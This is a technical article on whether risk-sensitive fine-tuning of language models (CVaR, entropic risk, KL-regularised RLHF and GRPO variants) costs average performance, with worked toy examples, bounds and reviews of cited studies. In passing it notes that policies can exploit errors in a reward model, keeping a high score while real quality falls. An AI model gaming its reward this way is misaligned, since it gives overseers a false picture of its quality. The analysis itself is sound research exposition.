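# Does risk-sensitive fine-tuning make models robust without lowering average performance?

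## What risk-sensitive fine-tuning changes and what counts as a performance tax

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers usually score the model's responses and adjust the model to raise the average score. Risk-sensitive fine-tuning replaces that average with a measure that gives some outcomes, most often the bad ones, more weight than others. Researchers use it where a rare failure, such as a chatbot abusing a user or a software agent deleting a database, matters more than a small gain in ordinary quality.

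The mathematics of risk-sensitive fine-tuning comes from finance and sequential decision-making, where robustness could reduce expected performance. For language models, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, report that risk-sensitive training improves the worst cases while matching or exceeding the average performance of ordinary training, a result they call "robustness without a performance tax". Whether this holds in general depends on which measure of performance is averaged and over which cases.

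### Training on the average

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the model on good example responses. They then collect several responses to the same prompt, ask annotators which they prefer, and use these preferences to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. In the last stage, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The risk-averse versions of RLHF discussed here change only this last stage.

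Researchers describe the model in that stage as a policy π: for each prompt x, a probability distribution over responses y. With r(x, y) for the reward, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model at the start of the stage. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it grows large when the new policy puts substantial probability on responses that the starting model found unlikely. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement. Without a price the policy may drift towards responses that exploit errors in the reward model, which is the reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for the penalty.

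The penalty for straying from the starting model can also be applied to each response separately. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a regularised reward, G = r − β log(π/π_ref), and ordinary training maximises the average of G. If a risk-sensitive method penalises low values of G, a response can count as a bad outcome because its reward is poor or because it strays far from the starting model.

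One variant of the last stage, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to one prompt and scores each against the others. Another, the preference game, replaces the reward model with the probability that a judge prefers one response to another. All of these methods are risk-neutral in their usual form because they maximise an average.

An average doesn't show how rewards are spread. A policy with ten equally likely outcomes, nine with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of −5, has a mean reward of (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4. A policy that earned exactly 0.4 every time would have the same mean, so risk-neutral training does not favor either one.

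### Two measures of the tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the ten-outcome policy, CVaR at 0.1 covers only the worst outcome and equals −5. CVaR at 0.5 covers the worst five, one −5 and four 1s, so it equals (−5 + 4)/5 = −0.2. CVaR at 1 covers all ten outcomes and equals the mean, 0.4.

CVaR has a hard edge: outcomes above the cut-off count for nothing. Entropic risk has no cut-off and weights outcomes exponentially. With strength λ it is

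−(1/λ) × log of the average of exp(−λ × reward).

At λ = 1, each reward of 1 contributes exp(−1), about 0.37, and the reward of −5 contributes exp(5), about 148.4. The ten terms average about 15.17, which has a natural logarithm of about 2.72, so the entropic risk is about −2.72. The single bad outcome makes up 98% of the sum of the ten terms, though it has a weight of only 10% in the mean reward. As λ approaches 0, the entropic risk approaches the mean reward.

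In *TAP*, a method for training tool-using agents, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat the same number as what economists call a certainty equivalent, the sure reward that a user with this degree of risk aversion would value as much as the uncertain one. The gap between the mean and the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, here 0.4 − (−2.72) = 3.12. The premium is zero only when the reward never varies.

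Now compare the uneven policy with a steady one that always earns 0.3.

| Summary of the rewards | Nine 1s and one −5 | Always 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| CVaR at α = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | −5 | 0.3 |
| Entropic risk at λ = 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| Entropic risk at λ = 1 | −2.72 | 0.3 |

Training on the mean selects the uneven policy, and so does training on CVaR at 0.9, which is too mild to change the choice. The other settings select the steady policy, which lowers average reward by 0.1. α and λ are risk parameters, and a result at one value may not hold at another.

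λ has a further complication, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiply every reward by ten and λ = 1 weights outcomes as λ = 10 did before. The scale can also shift within a single run: Dong and colleagues point out that as a policy settles, its responses to a given prompt earn more similar rewards, so a fixed λ has less and less effect. They rescale the rewards within each group of samples to prevent this. Two papers that both use λ = 1 may therefore be testing quite different degrees of caution. (Notation differs as well. Dong and colleagues write the parameter as a negative β, and Horwitz and colleagues write it as τ.)

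### Where the risk enters

The meaning of "the worst outcomes" depends on what varies. A method can focus on the worst responses to a single prompt, the worst prompts, the worst-served group of prompts or annotators, or the opponents against which a response does worst.

Liu and colleagues take the tail over responses. For each prompt they compute the CVaR of the regularised reward, then average the results over prompts. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) takes it over groups of users, and optimises for the group whose preferences the model currently fits worst. (Its authors also abbreviate their method to GRPO, though it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimisation.)

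When a judge compares responses in pairs, the result also depends on the opponent. One response might beat each rival half the time, while another always beats half of its rivals and always loses to the rest. Both have a win rate, or share of comparisons won, of 50%, but the CVaR at 0.5 over rivals is 50% for the first and zero for the second.

These choices are not interchangeable. Suppose each of ten prompts yields nine rewards of 1 for every −5. Every prompt then averages 0.4, so a method that targets low-scoring prompts has none to target, even though the worst tenth of responses to each prompt scores −5. The pooled rewards are the same if nine prompts always yield 1 and the tenth always yields −5, but now the worst tenth of prompts averages −5. Because rewards no longer vary within a prompt, a per-prompt CVaR averaged over the prompts equals the overall average of 0.4.

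Risk-sensitive methods can mix hard prompts with unlucky responses. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) draw a batch of prompts, generate a response to each, and gradually restrict training to the lowest-scoring part of the batch, which contains both. Liu and colleagues describe this method as a CVaR over the responses to each prompt, but the batch procedure ranks responses to different prompts together. In Chaudhary and colleagues' reported results, the tail means the prompts that were most negative or toxic to begin with.

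Accounting for opponent risk does not by design protect a policy against its own rare failures, though it may help. The formula of Horwitz and colleagues gives each response a risk-adjusted score against the range of rivals, then takes the ordinary average of those scores over the policy's own responses. A terrible response therefore lowers the policy's value only in proportion to how often the policy produces it.

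Horwitz and colleagues distinguish risk over opponents or annotators, which changes the policy that training aims at, from risk over prompts, which leaves the target for each prompt unchanged and affects only which prompts training prioritizes. With unlimited capacity and data, these priorities would not affect the final policy, but they matter in practice because one set of model weights has to serve every prompt.

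### Three yardsticks for the tax

The performance tax is the average performance lost by choosing risk-sensitive over risk-neutral training, given the same data and compute. It differs from the better-known alignment tax, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines as a model's general performance before safety training minus its performance afterwards. Suppose a model scores 60 before fine-tuning, 70 after risk-neutral training and 66 after risk-averse training. There is no alignment tax, since both versions improved, but the performance tax is 4 points. If the scores were instead 70, 64 and 64, the alignment tax would be 6 points and the performance tax would be zero. Comparing a risk-averse model only with the model before fine-tuning therefore doesn't measure the performance tax.

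"Average performance" then needs a yardstick, and the literature uses at least three.

The most direct measure of average performance is the average of the trained reward, which risk-neutral training maximises. Proofs about trade-offs mostly concern this measure. It can be calculated with or without the KL penalty, and the two versions can move in opposite directions. During training, Chaudhary and colleagues saw their risk-averse model's task reward rise above the ordinary model's, while its average return, which includes the penalty, fell below. They attribute the fall to fewer high-return episodes in each batch. If they are right, the fall partly reflects their own selection of low-return episodes, and not all of it should be counted as a performance tax.

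Users care about success at the task, and reward is only a proxy for it. In the agent tasks of Dong and colleagues, checking for a hidden hazard slightly lowers the reward in every episode. An agent that always checks therefore gets a lower average reward when hazards are rare enough, yet it may finish just as many tasks. Conversely, a policy that has learned to exploit a flawed reward model can keep its average reward while real quality falls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and had a separate language model grade the responses for safety as a cross-check. Win rate is close to the trained reward when the same judge is used in training and testing, and closer to task success when the judge is independent.

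A task-success rate also depends on which episodes it includes. Dong and colleagues count completion only in episodes without a hazard and report harm in hazardous episodes separately. This is a sensible way to check whether a cautious agent has started refusing tasks, but it doesn't measure average performance across all episodes.

The remaining measure is general ability outside the task. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as the mean score on benchmarks that do not overlap with the alignment data. Dong and colleagues use tests of instruction following and function calling. A model can maintain its performance on its training task and still lose general ability. Most such studies measure the loss relative to the starting model, so a reader who wants the performance tax has to subtract the risk-sensitive model's score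 from the risk-neutral model's score.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The first things to match when comparing models for a performance tax are data and compute. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) studies alignment rewards, not risk, but it is a useful example because it compares capabilities with those of a baseline trained with matched compute.

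Comparisons should also account for the number of sampled responses. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with a simpler method that trains only on correct samples. In one comparison, both methods drew 19,200 responses. GRPO drew 8 responses to each of 8 prompts at each of 300 steps, and the simpler method drew 192 responses to each of 100 prompts. The paper states that its central comparison matched the prompts but not the number of samples (14,016 against 19,200). In risk-averse training, fewer responses influence the update even when sampling is equal, because CVaR at 0.1 uses only about ten of every hundred responses. Giving the risk-averse method a larger batch to compensate is reasonable only if the risk-neutral method gets the larger batch too.

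The condition most easily overlooked is how far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets of its earlier abilities. In a toy experiment with handwritten digits, reinforcement learning and supervised training followed the same curve relating divergence to forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. So a risk-averse model may keep its general ability simply because it moved less from its base, or gain reward because it moved further.

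Two methods trained with the same β can still end up at different distances from the reference model, because their objectives affect the policy more or less strongly. Chaudhary and colleagues adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, but they measure it only on the low-scoring responses they have selected, so the distance over all responses could still differ. It is better to train each method at several values of β and plot reward against distance, as *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) does, so that methods can be compared at the same distance.

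Tuning effort can also affect the comparison. Dong and colleagues give all their trained methods the same hyperparameters, and Horwitz and colleagues do so for their preference-game methods. Shared settings are simple and transparent, but they may suit one method better than another. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that its default settings had been optimised for the rival algorithm. *Is it RL or Data?* deliberately favours the simpler baseline method by giving it 27 tuning runs and doing no hyperparameter search for GRPO, so that poor tuning of the baseline cannot explain a GRPO win.

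A risk-averse method also has a parameter, α, that its risk-neutral counterpart lacks. If researchers train at five values of α and compare the best result with a single risk-neutral run, the best of the five will tend to look better than the baseline by luck, even if all six models are equally capable. Researchers can avoid this by giving the baseline as many runs, or by choosing α on one set of prompts and measuring the tax on another.

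## When optimising the worst outcomes must lower the average

If risk-neutral training finds the policy with the highest average reward, risk-sensitive training can only match or lower that average. This assumes that both methods choose from the same set of policies, that both averages cover the same prompts, and that the average is the one risk-neutral training maximised, including any KL penalty. If an experiment finds a higher average after risk-sensitive training, either one of these assumptions failed or risk-neutral training stopped short of its maximum, perhaps because it learned from a limited sample.

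### How large the tax can be

Dong and colleagues derive an upper limit. A policy's mean reward is its certainty equivalent (CE) plus its risk premium. Let π_N be the policy with the highest mean and π_R the policy with the highest certainty equivalent. The tax is the difference between their means:

tax = [CE(π_N) − CE(π_R)] + [premium(π_N) − premium(π_R)].

The first bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher certainty equivalent than π_R. Therefore

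0 ≤ tax ≤ premium(π_N) − premium(π_R).

The same subtraction works for CVaR, with the gap between mean and CVaR as the premium.

In the earlier example, the uneven policy earns nine rewards of 1 and one of −5, while the steady policy always earns 0.3. If training selects the steady policy, the average reward falls by 0.1, from 0.4 to 0.3. The steady policy has no risk premium, so the upper limit on this loss equals the uneven policy's premium. That limit is 3.12 at λ = 1, about thirty times the actual loss, and 0.19 at λ = 0.1.

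The limit is more useful when risk aversion is mild or rewards have a narrow range. For small risks, the premium is roughly λ/2 times the variance of the reward. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, also caps any policy's premium at λ × range²/8. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the loss in average reward at the optimum is therefore at most 0.0125 on any task. Finding no loss at such a setting is weak evidence that the method avoids a trade-off, because the bound already guarantees that any loss at the optimum is small.

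The two policies also show how the tax depends on the risk parameter. For α of 0.1 or more, the worst fraction α of the uneven policy's outcomes includes all of the −5s and enough 1s to fill the rest, so

CVaR = [0.1 × (−5) + (α − 0.1) × 1]/α = 1 − 0.6/α.

This equals 0.3 at α = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857. The steady policy has a higher CVaR than the uneven policy below that point and a lower one above it. With entropic risk, the switch comes at a λ of about 0.056. The tax therefore jumps from zero to 0.1 when α falls below 0.857, and tightening α further, from 0.8 to 0.1, does not increase it. With many policies to choose from, there can be many such jumps, and a study that tries only two or three values of α may miss them.

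### When one policy is best on both measures

Optimising the worst outcomes need not lower the average if the same policy has the highest mean and the best tail. A policy is guaranteed to have both if it stochastically dominates every other policy, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given reward level. For example, a policy with nine rewards of 1 and one of 0 dominates the uneven policy. A dominant policy does at least as well as the policies it dominates on the mean, CVaR at every α and entropic risk at every λ.

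Dominance is sufficient to avoid this trade-off, but not necessary. Dong and colleagues trained a simple learner to choose among seven maize-planting dates, with yields drawn from a crop simulator. One date was best both on average and in the worst case. GRPO chose it with probability 0.988, and their risk-averse method, TAP, chose it with probability 0.995. Expected yields were almost identical, at 4,143 kg per hectare for GRPO and 4,147 for TAP.

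With a pass-or-fail reward on a single prompt, there can be no conflict. Suppose a policy earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If α is no larger than the failure probability 1 − p, the worst fraction α consists entirely of failures and CVaR is 0. If α is larger, the tail contains all the failures and a share α − (1 − p) of passes. Dividing that share by α gives

CVaR = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

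A higher p never lowers CVaR, so CVaR never ranks a policy with a lower pass rate above one with a higher pass rate. But it can rank them equally. At α = 0.1, CVaR is zero for every p up to 0.9, so policies that pass 20% and 80% of the time tie. If the model starts in that flat region, CVaR training doesn't reward improvements within it, and average performance can suffer even though the two objectives never rank two policies in opposite orders. Entropic risk has no flat region because it strictly increases with p.

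Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove the same result for classification error. A deterministic classifier is either right or wrong on each example, so its CVaR error is min(1, average error/α). A classifier with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest CVaR error. If the lowest achievable average error is α or more, every classifier has a CVaR error of 1. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) had already found this equivalence for a related family of worst-case objectives. Both results concern the number of errors, but developers usually train classifiers on a smooth substitute for it, and the model with the lowest average loss on that substitute can differ from the one with the lowest tail loss.

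The result also fails for randomised classifiers. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each 90% accurate, where at least four are correct on any given example. Each classifier alone has a CVaR error of 1 at α = 0.1. Picking one at random for each prediction keeps the average accuracy at 90% but cuts the CVaR error to 0.2, because no example has more than a 20% chance of being misclassified.

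Language models usually sample their answers, so they are randomised in this sense. The formula above still applies, with p as the overall pass rate, if a method pools individual responses from all prompts and ranks them as passes and failures, but not if it ranks prompts by their pass rates. For example, a model that always solves nine prompts and never solves a tenth has an average pass rate of 90%, but zero on the worst tenth of prompts. A model that solves each prompt 85% of the time has a lower average, but its pass rate on the worst tenth is also 85%.

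On a single prompt, the conflict between the mean and the tail also disappears when rewards are not pass-or-fail. Suppose a reward model gives every response a fixed score. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, it can put all its probability on the top-scoring one and earn the top score every time, which no policy can beat on the mean or on any measure of the tail. If the uneven policy's −5 came from one bad response to a prompt, the policy could stop producing that response, so there is a trade-off only if something prevents it from doing so.

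### What creates a trade-off

For the tax to be positive at the optimum, no available policy can be best on both measures, and the risk parameter must be strong enough to change which policy training selects. Any of these can put the two measures in conflict:

- A hidden hazard makes the usually better action occasionally disastrous, and the policy can't see when.
- A precaution prevents the disaster but costs something every time.
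- One set of model weights serves easy and hard prompts, and improving some makes others worse.
- A penalty for leaving the starting model stops the policy from dropping its bad responses altogether.

Dong and colleagues isolate the hidden hazard in a second toy problem. A safe action always earns 0.6. A risky action earns 1.3 nine times in ten and −1.5 otherwise, so it averages 1.02. GRPO learned the risky action, while TAP learned the safe one and so earned 0.42 less on average. When the risky action's usual reward was cut to 0.3, below the safe action's 0.6, both methods learned the safe action.

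They repeated the test with US annual financial returns from 1927 to 2025. Stocks returned 12.2% on average but lost an average of 14.4% in their worst 25% of years. Short-term government bills returned 3.3% on average and about 0.2% in their worst 25% of years. GRPO ended up almost always choosing stocks and TAP almost always chose bills, so the tax was 8.9 percentage points a year, which is most of the available return. The learner had to put everything into one asset each time, and a cautious choice might have cost less if it could have split its money.

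A precaution turns the same conflict into a question of price. In Dong and colleagues' worked example, an agent that acts directly earns a normal reward, but loses Δ with probability p when a hazard is present. An agent that checks first avoids the loss and pays δ every time. Risk-neutral training selects the check if δ is below the expected loss pΔ. Training on entropic risk selects it if δ is below

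(1/λ) × log(1 − p + p × exp(λΔ)),

which is larger than pΔ whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. With Δ = 1.5, p = 0.1 and λ = 2, the two thresholds are 0.15 and about 0.53. A check that costs 0.3 lies between them, so the two methods disagree and the tax is 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. CVaR gives the same choice as entropic risk here for any α below 0.5.

If the check lowers performance by almost 0.53, the tax rises to almost 0.38, the whole risk premium of acting directly. No tighter upper limit on the tax therefore holds in general. A check that lowers performance by less than 0.15 creates no tax, because risk-neutral training selects it too. The conflict also disappears if the hazard is never present or always present. Dong and colleagues use the latter case to explain ordinary safety training, where the request itself is harmful and every attempt to fulfil it does damage.

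The tax also depends on how heavily the reward penalises harm. If the designer raises Δ from 1.5 to above 3, the average loss from acting directly exceeds 0.3, and risk-neutral training should select the check as well. GRPO may not respond this way, because it rescales rewards within each group of samples. Dong and colleagues prove that this rescaling caps the influence of a larger penalty.

When a model has limited capacity, optimising the worst outcomes can lower the average even without a hidden hazard. Suppose 80% of prompts are easy and 20% are hard, and the model can be trained to reach either of two results. The first solves 95% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, for an average of 80%. The second solves 85% and 40%, for an average of 76%. Training on the worst fifth of prompts selects the second, which lowers the average by 4 points. A model with more capacity might solve 95% of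 easy prompts and 40% of hard ones, and training on either the average or the worst fifth would select that result.

*Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025) states that the risk-averse optimum makes the best decision in every context if the set of policies is rich enough to include such a policy and the risk measure taken over contexts rises with any improvement. Entropic risk meets the second condition, but CVaR doesn't, because it ignores improvements above the cut-off. So training on the CVaR over prompts can leave performance on easy prompts worse than it needs to be, even with unlimited capacity.

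In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) show how such conflicts arise during training. They study pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a prompt with success rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is risk-seeking over responses, since only the best of the k answers counts. It is risk-averse over prompts, because it rises more slowly as p increases, so a gain in p on a hard prompt counts for more than an equal gain on an easy one.

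On any single prompt, pass@k and the ordinary success rate, pass@1, rise and fall together. Training on pass@k multiplies each prompt's contribution to the update by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the prompt's success rate. For k = 8, this weight is about 3.8 at a success rate of 10% and less than a millionth at 90%. If the changes that help hard prompts hurt easy ones, the weighted update can lower the average success rate. Barakat and colleagues prove that this can happen only if improving some prompts conflicts with improving the average. If the changes that help each prompt are compatible, reweighting the prompts does not lower pass@1 for a small enough update.

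When a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, was trained on pass@8 for 500 steps, pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.40 over five runs. These changes are relative to the model before training, whereas the performance tax is the gap in pass@1 relative to a model trained on pass@1. That training would probably have raised pass@1, making the tax larger than 2.40 points. The experiment updated only about 2.6 million added parameters, and prompts may interfere with each other less when training can change the whole model.

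### How the KL penalty changes the trade-off

A KL penalty limits the drop in average performance by keeping the risk-sensitive policy and the average-optimising policy close to the same starting model. If the penalty's weight, β, is very large, neither policy moves much and the drop is close to zero. A smaller β lets the policies differ more, but the size of the drop also depends on whether the penalty is applied inside or outside the risk measure.

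*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) puts it outside. The paper concerns diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, but the mathematics carries over. Once the cut-off η between the tail and the rest is fixed, the problem becomes ordinary KL-regularised training with an adjusted reward. For a language model trained on the CVaR of its reward, this gives

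π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(−max(0, η − r(y))/(αβ)),

whereas ordinary training gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Responses above the cut-off keep their original proportions, so training gives up any gain from replacing good responses with excellent ones. Below the cut-off, rewards are divided by αβ instead of β, as if the KL penalty were weaker.

Risk-averse training can raise average reward while lowering average reward minus the KL penalty, which is what risk-neutral training maximises. Suppose the starting model passes a test half the time and the penalty has weight β = 1. Risk-neutral training raises the pass rate to 73%, and training on CVaR at 0.5 raises it to 88%. But the CVaR-trained model's KL divergence from the starting model is 0.33 instead of 0.11, so its average reward minus the penalty is 0.55 instead of 0.62. Risk-neutral training with β = 0.5 would have produced the same 88%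 policy, so the higher pass rate comes entirely from moving further from the starting model.

Liu and colleagues put the penalty inside the CVaR, which they apply to the regularised reward G = r − β log(π/π_ref). The risk-neutral optimum gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Substituting that into G cancels the rewards, so every response has the same G. In the example above, G is 1 − log(0.73/0.5) for a pass and 0 − log(0.27/0.5) for a failure, and both equal 0.62. Because G doesn't vary, its CVaR equals its mean at every α, and no policy can achieve a higher CVaR. Perfect optimisation would therefore produce the same policy at every α, with no loss of average reward and no extra protection against the worst outcomes.

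That calculation assumes that the policy can take any form on each prompt and that the response alone determines its reward. A hidden hazard breaks the second assumption, because the same response earns different rewards on different occasions.

In practice, α makes a difference. Liu and colleagues used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train models at fixed risk levels, then scored the harmfulness of their responses, with higher scores being safer. On the worst fifth of outcomes, a model trained at α = 0.1 scored 8.48 and one trained at α = 0.9 scored 5.57. This gap is far larger than the variation between runs. It must come from something the calculation leaves out, such as limited capacity, incomplete training, or the procedure itself, which selects low-reward episodes before applying the KL penalty.

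A KL penalty cannot replace risk aversion either. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) links the two by expressing entropic risk as the average reward under the worst alternative distribution, with a KL penalty that keeps the alternative near the original. This penalty limits how far an imagined adversary can move towards bad outcomes, whereas the one in ordinary fine-tuning limits how far the policy can move towards good outcomes. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a related technique, a bonus for random behaviour, can lower CVaR by any chosen amount in a suitably constructed problem.

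### Did earlier studies avoid the conflict?

Dong and colleagues argue that earlier risk-sensitive methods for language models targeted settings where the risk measure and the mean select the same policy, such as reasoning tasks with pass-or-fail rewards and requests that are harmful in every outcome. They think the two objectives select different policies only when a hidden state varies between attempts at the same request. If they are right, earlier reports that risk-sensitive training didn't lower average performance don't show that the same holds where the objectives conflict.

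Their argument holds for a single prompt. They show that with two reward levels, risk-sensitive versions of GRPO push every response in the same direction as GRPO, and only the strength differs. A third level can reverse the direction. For example, suppose that out of ten attempts at a task, eight act directly and earn 1, one checks first and earns 0.8, and one acts directly, causes harm and earns −0.5. The mean is 0.83, so GRPO slightly discourages checking. TAP's weighting gives the harmful attempt almost all of the negative signal and strongly encourages checking.

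The word "only" is too strong, however. Barakat and colleagues used pass-or-fail rewards with no hidden state, and average success still fell. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that risk-sensitive methods shift emphasis between prompts, but even if the risk-sensitive and average objectives have the same optimum on each prompt, they can still have different optima when one set of weights has to serve every prompt.

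The argument also doesn't describe all the earlier work accurately. Chaudhary and colleagues used graded scores for sentiment and toxicity, and a model can continue a hostile opening well or badly. They also selected the worst episodes across prompts, so limited capacity could create a conflict. In their film-review task, tightening α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average trained reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but reduced fluency, with perplexity (how unlikely a fixed sample of good text is under the model) rising from 46.3 to 48.6.

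The argument also doesn't cover the preference games of Horwitz and colleagues, which Dong and colleagues do not cite. A policy in such a game doesn't control its opponent's response, so the opponent acts much like a hidden state. Suppose one response always beats 60% of rivals and always loses to the rest, while another has a 55% chance against every rival. The second has the higher CVaR at 0.5 (55% against 20%), but choosing it lowers the average win rate from 60% to 55%. Horwitz and colleagues write that their games "are not a tradeoff", but their main theorems concern whether an equilibrium exists and how quickly training finds it. They support their claim about average win rates with experiments.

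Those experiments also need careful interpretation because the opponent in self-play changes along with the policy, so risk-neutral training doesn't maximise the win rate against any fixed third model. A risk-averse policy could win more often against such a model than a risk-neutral one, even if both training methods reached their exact optimum.

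## How limited samples change the cost

A real training run does not reach the exact optimum. It learns from a finite number of prompts and responses and stops after a finite number of updates. The tax that an experiment measures is therefore

tax at the optimum + average lost because risk-sensitive training misses its own optimum − average lost because risk-neutral training misses its own.

The last loss can't be negative, so any shortfall in risk-neutral training shrinks the measured tax and can turn it into a gain. The middle term usually adds to the tax, since risk-sensitive training gets less information from the same samples. It can be negative if the run ends with a less cautious policy than the chosen risk parameter implies.

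### Learning from a fraction of the samples

The standard way to optimise CVaR at level α is to sample N outcomes and update the policy on only the worst αN. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, note that α often lies between 0.01 and 0.05. They trained on batches of 400 episodes, so α = 0.05 left 20 episodes to learn from and α = 0.01 left four.

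*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) works out how much computation it takes to minimize CVaR for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one. Getting within ε of the lowest average loss takes on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, while getting within ε of the lowest CVaR takes on the order of 1/(αε²). The paper proves that no method can improve on the CVaR rate in the worst case, logarithmic factors aside. At α = 0.1, CVaR therefore takes ten times the computation for the same accuracy, or has about three times the error for the same computation. The losses of language models aren't convex in their weights, so this result is only a guide for them. It also concerns error in the CVaR, which doesn't convert directly into average performance.

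Liu and colleagues use a second network to predict the cut-off η between the tail and the rest for each prompt and risk level, instead of picking out the worst samples. A response with regularised reward G then gets the score η − (1/α) × max(0, η − G). This does not recover the lost information, because every response above η gets the same score and the policy can't learn from differences among good responses. At α = 0.1, the score also multiplies each shortfall below η by ten, including any noise in it. For methods that learn the threshold alongside the model, Levy and colleagues' worst-case bound grows with 1/α², a factor of 100 at α = 0.1. Liu and colleagues' own bound on the gradient error is of order 1/(BN) + 1/B for B prompts with N responses each, so sampling more responses per prompt can't make up for having too few prompts.

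A comparison at equal compute includes this handicap. It is a reasonable way to estimate how much average performance a developer with a fixed compute budget will lose, but it overstates the conflict between the two objectives. Repeating the comparison with larger batches for both methods would separate the loss caused by sampling, which should shrink, from the loss caused by the objective, which should remain.

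### When every outcome in the tail is the same

CVaR training can also stall completely. The standard update weights each episode in the tail by how far its return falls below the cut-off. Suppose the worst 25% of episodes all have the same return and α is 0.05. The cut-off then equals that return, so every tail episode gets zero weight. Because the update also ignores every episode above the cut-off, the gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues call such a block of identical bad outcomes a tail barrier. Pass-or-fail rewards on a single prompt produce one whenever the failure rate exceeds α, which is the region where CVaR is flat.

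The result is what they call "blindness to success". The policy may already succeed some of the time, but those episodes never reach the optimiser. A lucky batch with very few failures would move the cut-off up to a success and restart learning. If a share w of outcomes sits in the barrier, the probability of any such batch in n steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(w − α)²).

With w = 0.25, α = 0.05 and batches of 400, this probability is below one in ten million, even over a million steps. Larger batches reduce it further because chance variation affects them less.

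A KL penalty inside the CVaR, as in Liu and colleagues' objective, gives the plateau a slight slope. If training raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.1, failures become rarer than under the starting model, so the regularised reward of each failure rises from 0 to −0.1 × log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.022. The CVaR rises by the same amount, while the average reward rises by 0.1. The policy therefore gets a training signal from the CVaR, but it is only about a fifth as strong as the signal from the average reward.

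Greenberg and colleagues show the problem in a maze. The agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts 32 points on average, though the amount varies widely. This path has the best average score, while a longer path around the zone has the best CVaR at 0.05. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these episodes was ever among the worst 5%. In most training steps, every episode in the worst 5% reached neither the guard nor the target and scored exactly −32, so the gradient was zero.

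Someone who measured only the average would see a large drop here, but most of it would not come from a trade-off between robustness and average performance. The long path also reaches the target and takes only some extra steps.

Their remedy starts with α at 1, lowers it linearly to its final value over the first 80% of training, then holds it there. Early on, every episode counts, so the model still learns from the successful ones. Chaudhary and colleagues do something similar for language models by gradually narrowing each batch.

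In the maze, though, gradual tightening alone produced an agent that took the short path, which Greenberg and colleagues attribute to the weaker risk aversion during the schedule. Starting from a policy already trained on the average produced the same result. To teach the agent the long path, they had to combine gradual tightening with a sampler that generated more episodes with a guard and higher charges, and then reweight the episodes to correct for the change. The sampler alone did not help. The combination requires some control over the training environment, which a developer has in a simulator but not always elsewhere.

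A run whose objective starts near the average and shifts slowly toward the worst cases can finish at the risk-neutral solution, which maintains average performance but adds no robustness. An unchanged average is therefore evidence that the model became robust without losing average performance only if its results on the worst cases also improved.

Two further tests by Greenberg and colleagues suggest that much of the loss in average performance can come from poor optimisation. In a server-allocation task, risk-neutral training ran four servers by default, and standard CVaR training always ran eight. Their combined method ran five and added more at peak load, which gave a better CVaR than the standard method and cost less on average. In a driving task at α = 0.01, standard CVaR training did worse than risk-neutral training even on CVaR.

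### Bias in estimated risk

Entropic risk uses every sample, but a finite sample gives a biased estimate of it. The training algorithm averages exp(−λ × reward) over m samples and takes −(1/λ) times the logarithm. The sampled average is right on average, but its logarithm isn't, because the logarithm is a curve. Errors in the sampled average cancel to first order. Their squares don't cancel, and the average squared error is the variance of the exponential term divided by m. Writing q for the true average of exp(−λ × reward), the leading part of the bias is

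variance of exp(−λ × reward) / (2λq²m).

It is always positive, so the estimate makes risky outcomes look better than they are. Doubling m halves it.

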